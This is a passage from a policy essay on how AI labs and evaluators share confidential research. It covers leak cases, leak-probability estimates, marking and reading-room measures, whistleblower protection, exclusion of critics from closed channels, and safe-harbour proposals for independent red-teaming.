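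The website system treated every uploaded file as public unless someone marked it private, the opposite of MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule. Somebody will eventually forget to change a setting, and that mistake may cause an irreversible leak if files are public by default, but usually only a delay if they are private.

### Secrets that change employers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was founding an AI company in China at the time. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

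A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, and the judge sentenced Ding more than three years after he had finished copying the files. The judge gave him one day less than 12 months in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

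Courts have more difficulty when someone may have carried a secret in memory. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain its secrets. One xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good, ruling that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI says Li never worked there and it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

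The ruling is reasonable, since engineers could hardly change jobs if they couldn't discuss their careers. But it offers little reassurance to a lab that has shared a simple training idea with a rival. If one of the rival's engineers remembers the idea and moves to a third company, there may be no copied file to find.

### Clues and rediscovery

People can reveal a secret while trying to protect it. If an evaluator tells a friend that she isn't testing models from Google or Meta, but refuses to answer when he asks about OpenAI, he can guess that she is testing OpenAI's models. METR (2026) warns its staff against such selective denials. It also warns them against putting sensitive details in the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

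Published research can also contain more than its authors realised. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, a newsletter from a company that sells security software, describes an analysis that found real login details and personal information in publicly available records of AI agents at work. If a published password still works, a reader may be able to use it to reach unpublished material without anyone leaking it.

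In the case of Meltdown and Spectre, outsiders worked out a still-secret processor flaw from the patches meant to fix it. Redactions can also be a clue because, as Bostrom pointed out, hiding an idea suggests that it is valuable.

Even if everyone trusted with a finding keeps it secret, other researchers may discover it independently and publish it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for people to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1977. Their version, known as RSA, went on to protect much of the early internet.

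### How likely is at least one leak?

Conjecture's calculation of how likely a group is to keep a secret also gives the chance of a leak. If each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how often people leak AI research. If it is each recipient's chance of leaking per year, how long the finding must stay secret matters as much as how many people know it.

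| Recipients | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 8% | 64% | 99% |

If each of *n* recipients has a small, independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. Making every recipient a quarter as likely to leak therefore helps about as much as cutting the list to a quarter of its size. Fifty people who each have a 0.5% chance of leaking are about as risky as twelve who each have a 2% chance.

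The table also shows why a finding under a short embargo can be shared with many recipients. Fifty companies that hold a jailbreak for a month are less likely to leak it than ten people who hold a training secret for a year. An early leak also does less harm under an embargo. If somebody leaks on day 20 of a 30-day embargo, attackers get the information ten days before its planned release, whereas a leaked training method may give rivals an advantage for years.

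Sharing a secret finding adds less risk of exposure if another team might rediscover it anyway. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another team will make the same discovery within a year. The finding then has a 30% chance of no longer being secret by the end of the year, even if the original team tells nobody. If they tell ten people who each have a 2% chance of leaking it that year, that chance rises to 43%, an increase of 13 percentage points. With no chance of rediscovery, telling the same ten people would raise it by 18 points, from 0% to 18%.

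It is easy to underestimate how many people have access to privately shared findings. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their security. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If 2,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them does is 86%.

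### One break-in, many victims

In practice, leaks from different recipients are correlated, because recipients often use the same software and suppliers. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to AI services. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) noted unconfirmed reports that the break-in had exposed information about customers' secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

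When recipients share a supplier, a secret can be less likely to leak than when their risks are separate. Suppose each of 50 recipients has about a 2% chance of leaking. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. If half of each recipient's risk instead comes from a supplier they all use, the chance falls to 40%, because some leaks that would have happened separately now happen together. Hackers who break into the supplier may get material from all 50 recipients at once, but if they all hold the same secret, one leak is usually enough to expose it anyway. Shared risk is much worse for a group whose members each hold a different secret.

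One leak can also help cause another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where to find the model by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers.

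If this account is right, the contractor's access and the Mercor information were more dangerous together than either alone. An organisation that loses a seemingly minor document should therefore tell its partners, who may know how someone could use it.

### Marked copies, reading rooms and shorter lists

A sender can give each recipient a slightly different copy, for example with small changes in wording, and compare a leaked copy with the originals to find out whose it was. Film studios do this with the copies they send to critics before a release. Marking copies deters people who would leak only if they expected to get away with it, and even an accidental mark can help, as it did in Microsoft's 2012 leak. But a mark can't stop a leak, and it can point to the wrong person if the copy was stolen from an honest recipient.

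Leakers can also remove identifying marks. In 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of secret drafts from trade talks between the European Union and the United States. It retyped the documents first because its copies contained features that could have identified their source. Someone leaking a short account of an AI training method could put it in their own words.

A reading room lets recipients study material without keeping a copy. It may be a room where phones are banned or a computer system that the owner controls. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA in a restricted environment instead of sending them the model. A restricted environment would very probably have prevented the leak, because nobody could memorise the model's billions of numbers. A reading room gives much less protection to an idea that fits in a sentence. It also slows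 down researchers who need their own tools, though trusted research environments like those used for medical records partly avoid this problem.

Sharing findings with fewer people reduces the risk from careless staff as well as dishonest ones. At METR, only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". This kind of separation limited the damage in March, when the attacker broke into the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. But restricting access also depends on knowing where sensitive material is stored, and it worked less well in May because some sensitive outputs were in a database meant for ordinary ones.

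METR also rehearses awkward questions with new staff, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. These habits take little effort and may be more useful than harsh penalties, since an employee who expects to be fired for a mistake may stay silent while the leak spreads.

An expiry date helps in two ways. If the owner agrees to publish on a set date, recipients have to keep the secret for less time. If recipients agree to delete their copies on a set date, a thief has less to find later. Neither suits every finding. A jailbreak may be harmless once developers have fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous in ten years. The sender also usually can't check that a recipient has deleted a file, which is another reason not to hand it over.

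None of these measures does much to prevent others from rediscovering a finding. Those who hold it can only watch for signs that others are getting close and decide in advance how to respond when someone does.

### When is a leak whistleblowing?

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later gave his side on a podcast. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, so the public account is one-sided.

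Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key technical secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After what he described as a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members, and received an official warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him several months later, it told him the memo was a major reason.

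The alleged leak involved a different document, about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public.

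The memo to the board resembles whistleblowing, because he was reporting a danger to people with the authority to act on it. The document he shared for feedback looks more like ordinary selective dissemination. Whether it was also a leak depends on what OpenAI had allowed, and an informal custom does little to protect an employee whose manager later objects. Written rules that list who may see each project, such as Conjecture's, would prevent most of these disputes.

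Leaking and whistleblowing can involve the same document. Under American law, the distinction depends mainly on why someone disclosed it and to whom. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Posting the same secret on Discord would not qualify, nor would the disclosure of the Google memo, which reported no wrongdoing.

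That immunity may not cover a researcher who is worried about a badly tested but legal model. California's SB 53 goes further by forbidding developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report the danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who can investigate. In June 2024, before the law existed, current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection and said that many of them feared retaliation.

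SB 53 protects a developer's employees, so it probably doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff who see the same danger. Their freedom to report it may depend on a nondisclosure agreement that the developer drafted. Anyone who signs one to receive sensitive research should make sure it explicitly allows them to report serious dangers to the authorities.

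## Do closed channels shut out critics, and what is lost?

Leaving someone off a distribution list makes a leak slightly less likely, but that person might have found a mistake. Sometimes an organiser deliberately excludes a group. More often, critics are left out because people share with their friends, universities can't afford the testing, or a security rule has an unforeseen effect on them.

| Who misses out | Usual reason | Did someone choose to exclude them? |
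|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | They have no institution to vouch for them, and terms of service can penalise their tests | Rarely by name |
| Academics without ties to a developer | They know few insiders, and deep tests are expensive | Usually not |
| Civil society groups | Guest lists are short, and agendas leave out their concerns | Partly |
| Scientists outside the US and UK | Governments restrict access by nationality | Often |
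| People who reject the organisers' picture of the risks | Organisers invite people who share their worries | Hard to tell |

An organiser can reverse a deliberate exclusion in a day, but changing who knows whom takes years.

### How people end up outside

Even close allies can be excluded. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated reason was the companies' nationality, not doubt about the British testers' skill or discretion. Scientists in most countries are in a weaker position than those in Britain because they have no similar institute, well known to developers,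 to ask for access on their behalf.

Critics can be left out when researchers share work with their friends, and this kind of exclusion is harder to see. Nobody seems to have measured directly who receives unpublished AI research, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied a related question, which is who writes papers together. It covers AI safety, which deals with dangers such as deceptive models and loss of control, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them using keywords and a language model. They then mapped which researchers had written together, ignoring anyone with only one paper.

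In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same camp, significantly more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a camp to 90.7%.

This is good evidence that the two camps rarely work together, but only indirect evidence about closed channels. All the papers are public, and people naturally write with colleagues who share their interests. Still, if safety researchers choose trusted readers from people they know, they will choose few ethics researchers, even without any hostility toward them.

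The same may be true of evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, that many evaluators share friends and beliefs about AI risk with developers' staff, which could create an ideological "monoculture". They also object that recent American laws and bills on evaluation concentrate on catastrophes. There may be no programme that checks, for example, whether hiring software treats disabled applicants fairly. This gap is real, though Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations with an interest in a broader market for evaluation.

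A lack of resources also excludes people. Rigorous outside testing is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations because it needs rare expertise, computing power and special access, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists practical problems that are worst for small teams. Developers tightly limit how fast outsiders can send questions, some faults appear only after hours of testing, and an update during testing can invalidate earlier results. A large evaluator can repeat the tests, but a doctoral student may have no grant money left to do so.

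Rules meant to protect secrets can also cut evaluators off from a company's internal critics. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in staff from four organisations as embedded evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

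OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But a company has little reason to put the employees most likely to criticize it on the approved list, and those employees may not approach an evaluator if their employer will hear about it first.

### The Bletchley guest list

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the text of the letter.

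The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They called the summit "a closed door event" that focused on speculative dangers from future systems, while the companies building those systems helped shape the rules. They wanted more attention to people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly refused a loan. The two complaints are connected because the people missing from the summit were the most likely to say its agenda was wrong.

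Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size explains why most applicants could not attend, but not how the organisers divided the places between companies and everyone else.

The letter is strong evidence that a large and varied group of organisations felt shut out. It is weaker evidence of what the summit lost, since the signatories wrote before it started and had their own policies to promote. They also called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", so some groups had been included. Bletchley was a diplomatic meeting rather than a place to share secret research, so the letter shows more about how organisers choose guests than about who gets to see sensitive findings.

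### A short list of approved ideas in biosecurity

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supports a small community working to prevent engineered pandemics. A member of that community wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fear of information hazards had damaged the group's thinking.

Senior people disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, and explaining where the line was could reveal a hazard. Newcomers therefore had to learn in private conversations, largely with staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, who had little time. Many deferred to their seniors. One researcher who commented on a draft described a "gospel" of approved projects, and was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light.

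The writer used protective equipment as an example of how secrecy weakens an argument. Buying good powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, at $500 each would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so that is around $8 billion a year before storage. A government would want to know what kind of pathogen could justify the expense, and the advocates could not safely describe one. A professor sympathetic to the community reportedly could not understand how it expected to solve a problem it couldn't discuss.

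This account comes from one insider and several anonymous people, and nobody has compared the quality of ideas in open and closed parts of the field. Someone who ran biosecurity grants at another funder replied that much of the silence had other causes, including the time it takes to write things up, relationships with donors, and public relations. This person admitted that their own organisation could be more open. That admission is more persuasive than the original complaint, because a funder has little reason to invent it. It also suggests an easy improvement, because people can publish what they withheld for convenience without revealing anything dangerous.

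The writer proposed a manual on what is safe to discuss, a hotline for newcomers' questions, and a private online forum. The manual would do the most to reduce deference, because it would let newcomers challenge the rules as well as follow them.

### Are independent alignment researchers working on old problems?

More than four years after MIRI made its research private by default, another writer on the forum asked whether independent safety research was becoming ineffective. By then, OpenAI had also stopped publishing details of its work. Someone outside these organisations might spend a year studying a weakness in a training method that developers have already abandoned, or rediscover a solution already recorded in an internal document.

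The writer suggested that several labs open a shared private research space to outsiders, who would accept nondisclosure terms and limits on publishing but would not become employees. The writer also saw the plan's main weaknesses: academics need to publish, so the space would mostly attract independent researchers, and each new member would increase the risk of a leak.

This is the weakest of the three complaints. The writer didn't identify a project that secrecy had made obsolete, though an outsider could hardly know of one. Someone who had earlier proposed a similar system found that it did not seem to solve a problem that any of the people they contacted had. That may mean that the harm is small, that researchers can't easily miss what they have never seen, or that the people most affected had already moved to other work.

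Some outside groups manage without much official access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that if developers cut off official relationships, it would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A group like that can risk annoying a developer, but it still can't examine evidence that the developer keeps internal.

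### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case against keeping evidence private. Cotra works at METR but wrote the September essay in a personal capacity. She argues that developers' statements about keeping AI under human control are too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less effort certifying them and more producing new evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

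Cotra expects rival developers to learn from this evidence. A company that reads how a competitor monitors its models can try the same method if the description is detailed enough. Researchers at AI companies told her they study each other's papers and risk reports, but she finds that these rarely include enough practical detail. Sharing the details privately would be socially and legally difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange some findings in private, but anyone can read a published report, and publishing one should raise fewer antitrust concerns.

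Publication would also let scientists outside the companies help write safety standards, which they now know too little to do effectively. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but would gain much less than company employees from faster development, so Cotra thinks they would accept less risk in return for speed. That is plausible, though it assumes that outside scientists will have time to study the evidence and won't depend on the companies for money.

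Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether its investigation was careful or just friendly to the company. Once evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, a company will find it harder to get away with choosing a lenient evaluator. This benefit is the hardest to get any other way, because private exchanges can inform rivals and managed access can inform a few scientists, but neither shows the public the evidence.

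Cotra accepts that evaluators will fall short of this ideal, because writing everything up takes time and developers need to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Six weeks after the essay, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic that fell much further short of the ideal.

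### Would attackers and rivals benefit too?

Some evidence would help attackers, such as a prompt that still defeats a model's safeguards. An evaluator can leave out the prompt and still report how many attacks it tried, how many worked and how serious the consequences were.

The danger of helping rivals is more serious, because Cotra wants rivals to learn. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents for bad behaviour helps other companies become safer and probably does little to make their models stronger. Estimates of how much each training method helps are riskier, for the reason Anthropic gave when it redacted METR's assessment. Many descriptions of safety training fall in between. Evaluators could therefore publish evidence about monitoring, accidents and internal procedures by default, and expect more redactions in evidence about training.

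Publication also doesn't let outsiders repeat every test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a result may require the model's weights, as EconoTimes reports. Even without access to the model, readers of a detailed report could find a bad survey question or an unjustified assumption.

### Would developers close the door?

If evaluators insisted on publishing everything, developers might stop giving them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers still decide whether outsiders get access, so this threat is credible.

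*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights and safeguards before an assessment begins. The evaluator would then know that the developer could not restrict access after an awkward discovery, and the developer could specify how to protect its secrets. Such terms could plausibly make developers more willing to open their systems to evaluators, but a developer may still refuse to let the public see the secrets it shares with them.

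Developers' other reasons for limiting access are weaker grounds for secrecy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators could leak proprietary information but are unlikely to. It also warns that more access could strain developers' staff. Publishing evidence that an evaluator has already seen adds little work for the company beyond checking it for secrets.

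Laws that require audits could reduce developers' bargaining power. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A developer that must admit an auditor can't threaten to keep everyone out, although it may still argue about what the auditor can see or publish.

Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. A company could keep its secrets, but it couldn't earn a favourable verdict by hiding facts an evaluator needed. They would give a neutral body binding powers to settle disputes over access. Both ideas would help even when the public never sees the evidence.

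### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Critics can also test products that a company has already released. But a researcher who tests whether a chatbot can be made to give dangerous advice may be breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms discourage honest research because researchers fear that companies will suspend their accounts or sue them.

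Some developers run access programmes for researchers. *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the conference version of the paper, calls them inadequate because they include a limited range of people, lack money and depend on companies' interests. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the team compared company practices for seven leading AI systems and found them "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Some researchers had to choose between waiting for a programme that didn't respond and risking their accounts.

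The paper proposed two voluntary promises, which it called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue people for good-faith research. Under the technical one, it would not close their accounts for it. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that the protection would apply even when the research exposed the company to criticism.

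A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), proposed that developers accept reports of many kinds of flaw, protect the people who send them, and share a system for passing reports to every affected company. Longpre and Appel, two of its 34 authors, summarised it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

Some of the same researchers have since built a form that can send one report to several developers and other organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a review of 12 existing reporting systems. Nine of those systems allowed public disclosure, but only three allowed anonymous reports, which matter to anyone afraid of losing their account.

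A safe harbour would especially help critics whom no organiser would invite, because they could start without anyone's approval. The main practical difficulty is that a company can't always tell from a prompt whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. Researchers could register in advance, but they would then give up their anonymity. Companies could instead reopen an account after a quick appeal, though the suspension would still interrupt some honest work.

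A safe harbour also covers only research on what outsiders can reach. A researcher with one could show that a released chatbot encourages delusions, but could not test an internal model or read a staff survey. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise if the research embarrasses it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress act to enable independent AI safety research, which could give researchers firmer protection.

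### Reserved places and public lists

Organisers could reserve places for sceptics at closed meetings and on evaluation teams. The CSET workshop on automated AI research showed that inviting opponents can make areas of agreement more credible. But organisers who choose the sceptics themselves may pick polite or ineffective ones, so they would do better to let outside groups nominate their own representatives, as trade unions do. Organisers should also look beyond the few people who already work in both safety and ethics, or every meeting will have the same critics.

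A sceptic who signs a strict nondisclosure agreement may become less useful to the public. If they remain unconvinced, they can't publicly explain why, and the organiser can still advertise that a critic took part. A place reserved for a critic should therefore come with the right to publish a dissent.

Publishing recipients' names would let outsiders see who was missing and study access directly. It would also give thieves a list of targets. For sensitive material, an organisation could instead publish how many people applied, how many it refused, and what countries and types of institution they came from. This would take almost no effort and reveal few secrets.

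California is trying to make the choice of evaluators depend less on personal connections. Under two laws passed in September 2026, the state will register AI auditors and officially recognise evaluators that can demonstrate expertise, independence and sound methods, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator with no connections at a developer could qualify. But the recognition scheme doesn't require developers to hire recognised evaluators, so they may still not be invited.

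### Dissents and expiry dates

When evaluators disagree, the minority could publish a short statement alongside the main report. The developer could redact secrets from the statement under the same rules as the report, but the dissenters could still say which conclusion they rejected and whether their reasons depended on withheld evidence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for disputes between evaluators and companies. A separate panel of evaluators would examine the disagreement, and anything it failed to resolve would stay visible in the record.

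The plan would still leave most critics with little to read. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result, what the evaluators had examined and the limits of their work. A dissent from someone with access would be valuable under these terms, but a critic would need to be granted that access first.

An expiry date on secrecy would eventually let people outside the closed channel check the research. The US government automatically declassifies many old records after 25 years unless officials have a specific reason to keep them secret. AI evaluators could use the same default with a much shorter period. According to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a secret test score may soon lose its commercial value. Other secrets would need a longer period or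 no expiry date at all.

A contract could, for example, make redacted passages public after 18 months unless the developer gives a specific reason for each one it wants to keep secret. If METR's November 2026 assessment had included that term, outsiders could start checking more of its reasoning in May 2028. That would be too late to influence decisions made in 2026, but evaluators who know critics will eventually see their evidence have good reason to be careful from the start.
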